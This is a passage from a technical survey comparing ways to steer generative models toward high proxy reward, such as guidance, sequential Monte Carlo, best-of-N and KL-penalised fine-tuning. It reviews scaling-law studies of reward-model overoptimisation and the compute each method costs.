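| OCBench, two blocks | 76.5% | 50.2% | 91.4% |
| OCBench, chamber | 61.8% | 51.6% | 73.3% |

Advantage guidance had the highest success rate in five of the seven groups. Best-of-N with the same critic slightly outperformed it on the OGBench tasks when N was large, but did worse on the demonstration tasks at every N tested. The critic also limited performance. On the one-cube tasks, nearly every method succeeded more often with a smaller critic, which Zhou and Levine attribute to overfitting in the larger one.

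### Following the gradient of a reward or classifier

If a reward model is differentiable, the sampler can add a multiple of its gradient to the base score function. But most reward models are trained only on clean outputs, while the sampler works on noisy ones. QGF predicts the clean action in one large step and takes the critic's gradient at that prediction. This uses the reward of the average outcome in place of the average reward of the possible outcomes. Suppose a noisy sample is equally likely to become −1 or 1, and the reward is $x^2$. Both outcomes have a reward of 1, but the predicted average is 0, where the reward and its gradient are 0.

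A classifier trained on noisy inputs avoids that problem, but its gradient can be wrong even if its predictions are almost perfect. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, prove this by adding fine ripples to the true probability of a label:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,\bigl[1+\delta\sin(n x_1)\bigr]$$

Here $x_1$ is the first coordinate of the input. The ripple changes the slope of the log probability by about $n\delta\cos(nx_1)$. If $\delta = 1/n$, the predictions become more accurate as $n$ grows, but the slope error stays the same size.

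In their simulation with 50-dimensional inputs, the ripple at $n$ = 1,000 changes the label's probability by at most 0.1% of its value, but the slope error reaches about 1. The true slope never exceeds 0.67, so the classifier's gradient often points the wrong way. As $n$ rose from 10 to 1,000, the KL divergence between true and predicted label probabilities fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.343. The true gradient has a mean square of about 0.18, so a gradient of zero everywhere would have been more accurate. With larger ripples, δ = $1/\sqrt n$, the predictions still improved, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

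These ripples are artificial, and the example does not show how common such errors are in trained classifiers. Sahu and colleagues also prove that accurate predictions do give accurate gradients if the classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities. If the KL divergence of its label predictions is ε², the mean squared gradient error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{d\,\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}$$

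ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and σ² the noise variance. The dependence on ε cannot be improved in general. Cutting the KL divergence a hundredfold therefore guarantees only about a tenfold cut in gradient error. They recommend choosing classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy, but note that typical deep networks may not satisfy all their conditions.

Small slope errors are more dangerous in high dimensions. Suppose a reward model has a spurious slope of 0.01 for each of the 150,000 colour values in a small image. Random changes of size 0.01 mostly cancel and typically alter the reward by only about 0.04, so the model can look accurate on ordinary images. But shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction of its slope adds 15 to the reward, and a viewer would hardly notice the change. This produces an adversarial image, which has a high score but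 is no real improvement.

The base score function can suppress such patterns. If a colour value is normally distributed with variance $v$ under the base distribution, a tilt of strength γ moves its average by $0.01\,\gamma v$. The 150,000 shifts together add $15\,\gamma v$ to the reward. This is 15γ when $v$ = 1, but only 0.0015γ when $v$ = 0.0001, as for fine pixel noise that real images seldom contain. The base distribution protects less against errors in features that vary widely among real images, such as colour saturation. Sahu and colleagues cite studies in which classifier guidance produced oversaturated or inconsistent images even though the classifier predicted the labels correctly.

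### Resampling unfinished images by reward

Sequential Monte Carlo, described earlier for text, can correct poor guidance in diffusion models too. Its diffusion versions include Feynman-Kac steering and twisted Monte Carlo. The partial outputs are now K noisy images, called particles. To estimate a particle's value $\hat V$, the sampler predicts the finished image and uses that prediction's $e^{r/\beta}$. The resampling weight is

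$$w=\frac{\hat V(x_{\text{new}})}{\hat V(x_{\text{old}})}\cdot\frac{p(x_{\text{new}}\mid x_{\text{old}})}{q(x_{\text{new}}\mid x_{\text{old}})}$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the base model's step and $q$ that of the step actually taken. If the steps are unguided, the second fraction is 1 and the weight is the same as for text. The steps must include fresh noise, since copies of the same image would otherwise stay identical.

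Twisted methods guide the steps towards high reward so that fewer particles are wasted, and the second fraction corrects for this guidance. As with text, the value estimates cancel in the end, so with enough particles the finished images follow the exponential tilt even if the gradients were misleading. With few particles, bad gradients can leave no good candidates to copy.

This correction makes the sampler follow the proxy reward, including its mistakes, so an adversarial image whose proxy reward really is high also gets a large weight. Resampling during generation also weakens the protection of having few candidates. Each round can multiply an image's probability by up to K, so three rounds with ten particles allow a density ratio of 1,000, compared with 10 for a single choice among ten finished images. With guided steps, the density ratio has no such limit.

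### Selecting among finished images

Soft best-of-N needs neither gradients nor predictions from noisy images. Jiao and colleagues apply it to the target distribution of classifier-free guidance by drawing N images from the ordinary conditional model and picking one with probability proportional to $p(y\mid x)^{\gamma-1}$. As N grows, the selected image's distribution approaches that target, which the guided sampler does not sample from correctly. A diffusion model does not directly provide $p(y\mid x)$, but the developer can estimate it by adding noise to the finished image and comparing how well the network removes the noise with and without the condition.

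In the previous section's one-number Gaussian example, at γ = 7, the target's KL divergence from soft best-of-100 is at most 0.02, compared with 33 from the deterministic guided sampler's distribution. But the target's average density ratio to the conditional model is 2.9, and these ratios multiply across independent features. If each image had 20 such numbers, the average ratio would be about 1.5 billion, and the developer would need a comparable number of draws. Guidance and particle methods steer images during generation because so few unguided samples would resemble the target.

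### Fine-tuning a diffusion model under a KL penalty

A developer can instead change the model's weights so that ordinary sampling produces high-reward images. The objective is again average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, and the exponential tilt maximises it. But a diffusion model does not provide the probability of a finished image, so the developer cannot compute the KL penalty directly.

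Jiao and colleagues describe a substitute that penalises the model for getting worse at removing noise from the original training images. They warn that it is only a bound and may be inaccurate. It also behaves more like the reversed KL divergence, because it averages over the original images instead of the new model's outputs. For example, a fine-tuned model might produce overrated images 5% of the time and otherwise behave like the base model, which produces them once in a billion samples. The reversed divergence would then be only 0.05, while the intended one would be 0.84. The substitute therefore protects variety better than it prevents new kinds of reward hacking.

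A stochastic sampler allows a penalty in the intended direction. Each step draws from a normal distribution, so if the fine-tuned and base models use the same variance $\sigma_t^2$ and have means $m_\theta$ and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the KL divergence of that step is

$$\frac{\lVert m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

Summing these terms along each of the new model's trajectories, then averaging over trajectories, gives the KL divergence between whole trajectories. The divergence between finished images cannot be larger, because applying the same operation to two random objects never increases their KL divergence, a result Lu states as the data-processing rule. If each of 50 steps shifts the mean by 0.2 standard deviations, the divergence between trajectories is 50 × 0.02 = 1.

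However, penalising whole trajectories can change the optimum. The exact tilt would also favour starting noise that leads to good images, but fine-tuning normally leaves the distribution of starting noise unchanged. The optimum matches the tilt when the finished image is independent of the starting noise, and otherwise generally only approximates it.

Training is also difficult. Zhou and Levine note that passing the reward's gradient back through every denoising step takes a lot of computation and can be unstable, and that treating each step as a separate action makes the reinforcement-learning problem much longer. Jiao and colleagues propose avoiding reinforcement learning by repeating the ordinary denoising training with each image weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. The method uses only existing images, so it does not search for new adversarial patterns, but it gives extra weight to any overrated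 images already in the training set. If β is small, a few high-reward images can dominate training. Frans and colleagues observed similarly uneven training signals when they weighted robot actions by exponentiated advantage.

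## How the methods compare in strength and cost

A developer choosing among these methods needs to know how much computation each takes and how much it can raise true reward before overoptimisation sets in. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the founding measurements at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning. Later studies still fit their curves.

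### Gold reward against distance from the base

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold rewards. They scaled the gold reward so that the base model averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

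Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. One formula fitted the gold reward for best-of-N and another fitted it for reinforcement learning. The other rows of the table follow from these formulas:

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ | $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
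| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is not the weight of a KL penalty. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N, gold reward peaks at $d$ = 2, where it is one standard deviation above the base model. The KL divergence is then 4, which takes about 150 samples. The gain would disappear only at a KL divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million samples. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the base model, because its slope becomes infinite there.

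Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6. Its predictions held up to N = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 candidates, the small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest (gold score 0.48). With 100, its top answer was a sentence about tornadoes (−0.34), and with 30,000 it was one about potholes (0.55). The pothole answer has a higher gold score than the sponge, so although the gold scores are a consistent target for the experiment, they are not the same as human judgement.

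### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimisation. For best-of-N, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every size and let only β fall as the proxy grew. A developer could use these trends to predict the peak for a reward model of a new size, at least in the same setting.

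More training data also helped, but the constants did not follow as clean a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised gold reward substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference.

The size of the optimised language model mattered less. The model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also about the same for both models. The experiments covered only these two sizes.

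"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports a result that counts against the usual argument for a KL penalty. Across several penalty weights, gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from the base. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, just as stopping early would. At a given KL divergence, the penalised models had a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward, so all the other experiments set the penalty to zero.

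The theory predicts the higher proxy reward, because the exponential tilt has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence. It does not imply that true reward will rise as well. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the model, so the runs without a penalty were still somewhat restrained.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise them. Each training step builds on the last, and some of the changes affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing how strongly different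 methods optimise.

Gao and colleagues also used the formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the value of collecting new comparisons during training. Suppose a developer divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and, before each one, trains a new proxy on comparisons of the current model's answers. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single stage. At the distance where the gold reward would peak with a single stage, ten stages would give 3.3 times the gain. They did not test this prediction, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages are too short.

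### What later studies confirm and change

Later experiments have often found the same rise and fall, but not always. Khalaf and colleagues found that with some weak proxies, any selection lowered true reward. Gao and colleagues' formulas with a positive α cannot describe that case, because they always start with a gain.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning curve to methods such as DPO, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic function of KL. Correcting the training objective for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

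The relation between data and peak reward, which Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly, is the subject of a recent study. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Let $n$ be the number of comparisons and $p$ the chance that a given response suits the prompt. Then

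$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1+2pn)\}}$$

The KL part follows from the inequality that limits an average by the KL divergence plus the logarithm of an exponential average. Applied to the true reward's excess over its base average, multiplied by any positive number $t$, it gives

$$t\cdot\text{gain} \le \mathrm{KL}+\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing the best value, $t=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, gives an upper limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ on the gain in average reward. This helps explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of KL at first. Best-of-N comes close to the limit when the reward model is perfect. With 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected value of the best draw is 3.24 above the mean, and the limit at the same KL divergence is 3.44.

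The data part arises because the rewards are independent, so a comparison gives information only about the responses in it. The $n$ comparisons contain at most $2n$ responses, of which a share $p$ suits the prompt. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of about $2pn$ responses, and the best of that many normal draws exceeds the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pn)}$.

To test the predicted dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen3 family with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues had worried that their own gold and proxy models might share errors, and using different families should reduce this risk. Aouad and colleagues trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

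For the smallest proxy, the peak gain in gold reward was nearly linear in $\sqrt{\log n}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992. The fit was almost as good for $\log n$, at 0.990, but much worse for $\sqrt n$ and $n$, at 0.803 and 0.571. With larger proxies and noiseless labels, the difference in fit between $\sqrt{\log n}$ and $\log n$ was statistically significant. When random noise changed a third of the labels, $\log n$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

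The experiment clearly shows that returns to data diminish fast, though it is less clear which formula describes them. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log n}$ by only a quarter. The fit also begins at 600 comparisons, which suggests that the threshold of about 2,000 does not apply to these newer models.

The experiment does not confirm the theory's explanation. It used new test prompts, so none of the candidate responses had appeared in a comparison, and the theory's model, taken literally, would predict no gain. Real reward models learn patterns that carry over to new responses. The construction that nearly attains the limit also uses a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the data, and with that proxy true reward levels off as KL grows and never falls.

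Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with $\log n$. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget would rise by 2.3 units of KL, which in best-of-N means about ten times as many samples. This is a useful first guess for tuning, but they fitted the height of the peak and did not test where it occurs.

They obtained nearly the same $R^2$ values for the exponential tilt as for best-of-N. However, they weighted the 8,192 sampled responses by their exponentiated proxy rewards instead of training a policy. This amounts to soft best-of-N and cannot make any output more than 8,192 times as likely. The result therefore provides little evidence about rarer errors, or about the extra KL that reinforcement learning uses.

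### What selection costs

For all but the smallest N, best-of-N needs about

$$N \approx e^{\mathrm{KL}+1}$$

samples to reach a given KL divergence. That is about 20 samples for a KL divergence of 2, 400 for 5 and 60,000 for 10. Each further unit of KL multiplies the cost by 2.7. The samples can run in parallel, so the user need not wait much longer, but the developer pays for all of them. Scoring adds to the bill, and a reward model as large as the base model roughly doubles the arithmetic per candidate.

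A better selection rule cannot, in general, avoid the need for this many samples. Sriraman and Block prove that matching a policy that makes some outputs M times as likely as the base model does can take about M samples, up to logarithmic factors, even with a perfect reward model. Selection therefore cannot move outputs as far from the base distribution as training can. If training has moved a reasoning model's long answers to a KL divergence of 100, best-of-N would need about $10^{44}$ samples to reach the same divergence.

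The choice of penalty greatly affects how many draws rejection sampling needs in the worst case. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the target under a χ² penalty has no density ratio above 11, so the sampler needs at most 11 draws on average. Huang and colleagues point out that the average for the exponential tilt can grow exponentially in 1/β, which here means up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 draws. The tilt needs this many only when high rewards are very rare. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the averages are 4.5 draws for the χ² target and 10 for the tilt.

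These averages don't include the draws needed to find the constant λ in the χ² weights, though in their experiments Huang and colleagues used the same samples to find λ and to run the sampler. A developer also needs to allow for more draws than the average, because the sampler may reject many in a row. If the average is 11, a limit of 50 draws keeps the chance of rejecting all of them below 1%.

A better guarantee also takes more samples. The following figures ignore constants and logarithms and assume that the reward model's root mean squared error ε is 0.01. Huang and colleagues' χ² sampler guarantees a shortfall of 0.01 with $1/\varepsilon$ = 100 samples, while best-of-N guarantees a shortfall of 0.046 with 22. Huang and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can achieve the smaller shortfall in every case with far fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ samples.

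### What training and guidance cost

Reinforcement learning and distillation do the extra computation during training, after which each answer takes a single generation. Suppose a training run takes as much compute as generating 9 million answers. Best-of-10 generates nine extra answers per request, so training uses less compute overall after a million requests. For a small service or a quick experiment, best-of-N uses less. It also lets the developer change N immediately, whereas changing the penalty weight usually requires another training run.

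Guiding each token with a value network requires generating one output and computing the value estimates. The compute for those estimates depends on the size of the network and on how many candidate tokens it evaluates at each step. Sequential Monte Carlo with K partial outputs generates about as much text as best-of-K and also needs value estimates.

Classifier-free guidance roughly doubles the work of each denoising step. A 32-step sampler makes 64 predictions instead of 32. Applying guidance at only 6 steps, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did with their large model, reduces the total to 38. Autoguidance can also save work, since the second network may be much smaller than the first.

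Generating one fully guided image takes about as much compute as generating two unguided images and keeping the better one, apart from the compute needed to score them. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of only 0.19 from the base distribution. In the one-number Gaussian example at γ = 7, the deterministic guided sampler reaches 4.81, which best-of-N would need over 300 samples to match. Guidance therefore takes far less compute to move away from the base distribution. The larger divergence doesn't necessarily mean better images, because part of it comes from overshooting the target and losing variety.

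### The constructed example at each method's best setting

The constructed example, in which the top 1% of outputs by proxy reward are worthless, shows why KL is a poor basis for comparison. The table gives four methods, each at the setting with the highest average true reward:

| Method | Average true reward | KL | χ² | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt, β = 0.095 | 0.806 | 1.35 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
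| Best-of-10 | 0.814 | 1.40 | 4.3 | 10 |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.029 | 0.839 | 1.62 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Top-quantile, M = 7 | 0.859 | 1.95 | 6.0 | 7 |

Top-quantile selection has both the highest KL divergence from the base and the highest true reward. Its true reward is highest because it raises the probability of the worthless outputs least. Its KL divergence is high because it never returns anything from the lower six sevenths of the base distribution, which does no harm here because those outputs really are worse.

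Each method's largest density ratio is also the average number of draws it needs, provided the developer already knows the tilt's normalising constant, the χ² penalty's λ or the top-quantile cut-off. In practice these values differ from prompt to prompt, and the sampler must estimate them from extra draws. Top-quantile selection with M = 7 averages a true reward of 0.807 with 7 draws, 0.831 with 14 and 0.853 with 70. Most of its advantage over best-of-10 therefore requires several times as many samples.

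Top-quantile sampling ranks first wherever the errors lie, as long as the developer can choose M for each prompt and draw enough samples. In all four methods, an output's density ratio never falls as its score rises, so each method's distribution is a mixture of top-quantile distributions with different cut-offs. For example, best-of-2 is equivalent to picking a cut-off percentile $a$ at random with density $2(1-a)$ and then sampling from the outputs above it. A mixture's average true reward is a weighted average of the average true rewards of its parts, so it cannot exceed that of the best cut-off.

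The order can reverse when one setting applies to many prompts. Suppose that on half of the prompts, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and equal the true reward. On the other half, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.01 and rank the outputs backwards, so that the true reward is 1 minus an output's score percentile. Best-of-N and top-quantile selection use only ranks, so their losses on the second half cancel their gains on the first, and their average true reward is 0.5 at every setting.

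The other two methods depend on the size of the scores, so the tiny differences on the second half have little effect on them. At β = 0.05, the exponential tilt averages 0.950 on the first half and 0.483 on the second, or 0.717 overall. The χ² penalty at the same β averages 0.689. The backwards ranking is an extreme assumption, but a reward model is probably less reliable when its scores hardly differ.

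A limit on KL divergence can also change the order of the methods. If the reward model is accurate everywhere, best-of-18 has the same KL divergence as top-quantile selection with M = 7, but best-of-18 has an average true reward of 0.947, compared with 0.929 for top-quantile selection. A penalty based on something other than the score can beat all four methods because it changes how the outputs are ranked. In the earlier calculation, a penalty that caught 90% of the worthless outputs gave 0.930.

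### Comparisons still missing

Guidance and best-of-N selection are the hardest pair to compare from the existing evidence. The image experiments described earlier compare guidance methods with one another, mostly by FID, while the best-of-N experiments report accuracy, gold reward or win rate. Jiao and colleagues link guidance to soft best-of-N, but the link is theoretical and doesn't show how their quality compares at equal computation. A fair test would give both methods the same computation and judge the finished images by a measure that neither had optimised.

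Zhou and Levine's robot experiments come closest to a direct comparison, since they used the same critic for both methods. But their results were too mixed to favour either method, and findings about robot actions may not apply to images or text.

Comparisons among selection methods also have gaps. Huang and colleagues did not tune N in their main comparison, Sriraman and Block did not test top-quantile selection in experiments, and Yu and colleagues combined caution with other methods only on school mathematics.

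### All methods side by side

In the table, $R$ is the highest possible reward when the lowest is 0. "Samples and scores" means complete outputs from the base model and their proxy rewards. Costs are per output, except for training costs.

| Method | What it limits | Tuning | Access needed | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Average log density ratio | β and training settings | Model weights | One training run, then one generation | Rare, badly overrated outputs can take over |
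| Exponential tilt by rejection sampling | Average log density ratio | β | Samples and scores, highest possible reward | Up to $e^{R/\beta}$ generations on average | Same as above, and often too slow |
| Token guidance by a value network | KL, approximately | β | Next-token probabilities, trained value network | One generation plus value estimates | Value errors build up along the output |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | KL, approximately | β and K | Next-token probabilities or denoising steps, value estimates | About K generations | Drops good candidates when K is small |
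| Best-of-N | Largest ratio, at most N | N | Samples and scores | N generations | True reward can fall as N grows |
| Best-of-Poisson | Largest ratio, at most 1 + μ | μ | Samples and scores | 1 + μ generations on average | True reward can fall as μ grows |
| Soft best-of-N | Largest ratio, at most N, and KL | N and β | Samples and scores | N generations | Wastes good candidates if scores are accurate |
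| Distilled best-of-N | No guaranteed limit | N or number of rounds | Model weights | One training run, then one generation | Can exceed the density ratio of real best-of-N |
| χ² penalty by rejection sampling | χ² and largest ratio, at most 1 + R/β | β | Samples and scores | About R/β generations, plus spare draws | Weak guarantee for win rate |
| Top-quantile selection | Largest ratio, at most M | M | Samples and scores | Several times M generations | Treats tiny and large score differences alike |
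| Log-probability penalty | Unlikely outputs | β | Samples, scores and log-probabilities | N generations | Favours short answers |
| Similarity bonus | Distance in meaning from other candidates | β | Samples, scores and embeddings | N generations plus embeddings | Favours mistakes that most candidates share |
| Caution | Unfamiliar reward-model features | λ | Samples, scores, internal features, trained predictor | N generations plus predictor | Misses familiar mistakes |
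| Reward-model ensemble | Scores on which models disagree | Weight on disagreement | Samples and several reward models | N generations, each scored several times | Misses mistakes that all the models share |
| Classifier-free guidance | No fixed limit; the base score keeps a weight of 1 | γ and noise interval | Conditional and unconditional predictions | About twice the work per guided step | Overshoots its target and loses variety |
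| Reward-gradient guidance | No fixed limit; the base score keeps a weight of 1 | γ | Denoising steps and reward gradients | One gradient per guided step | Adversarial outputs |
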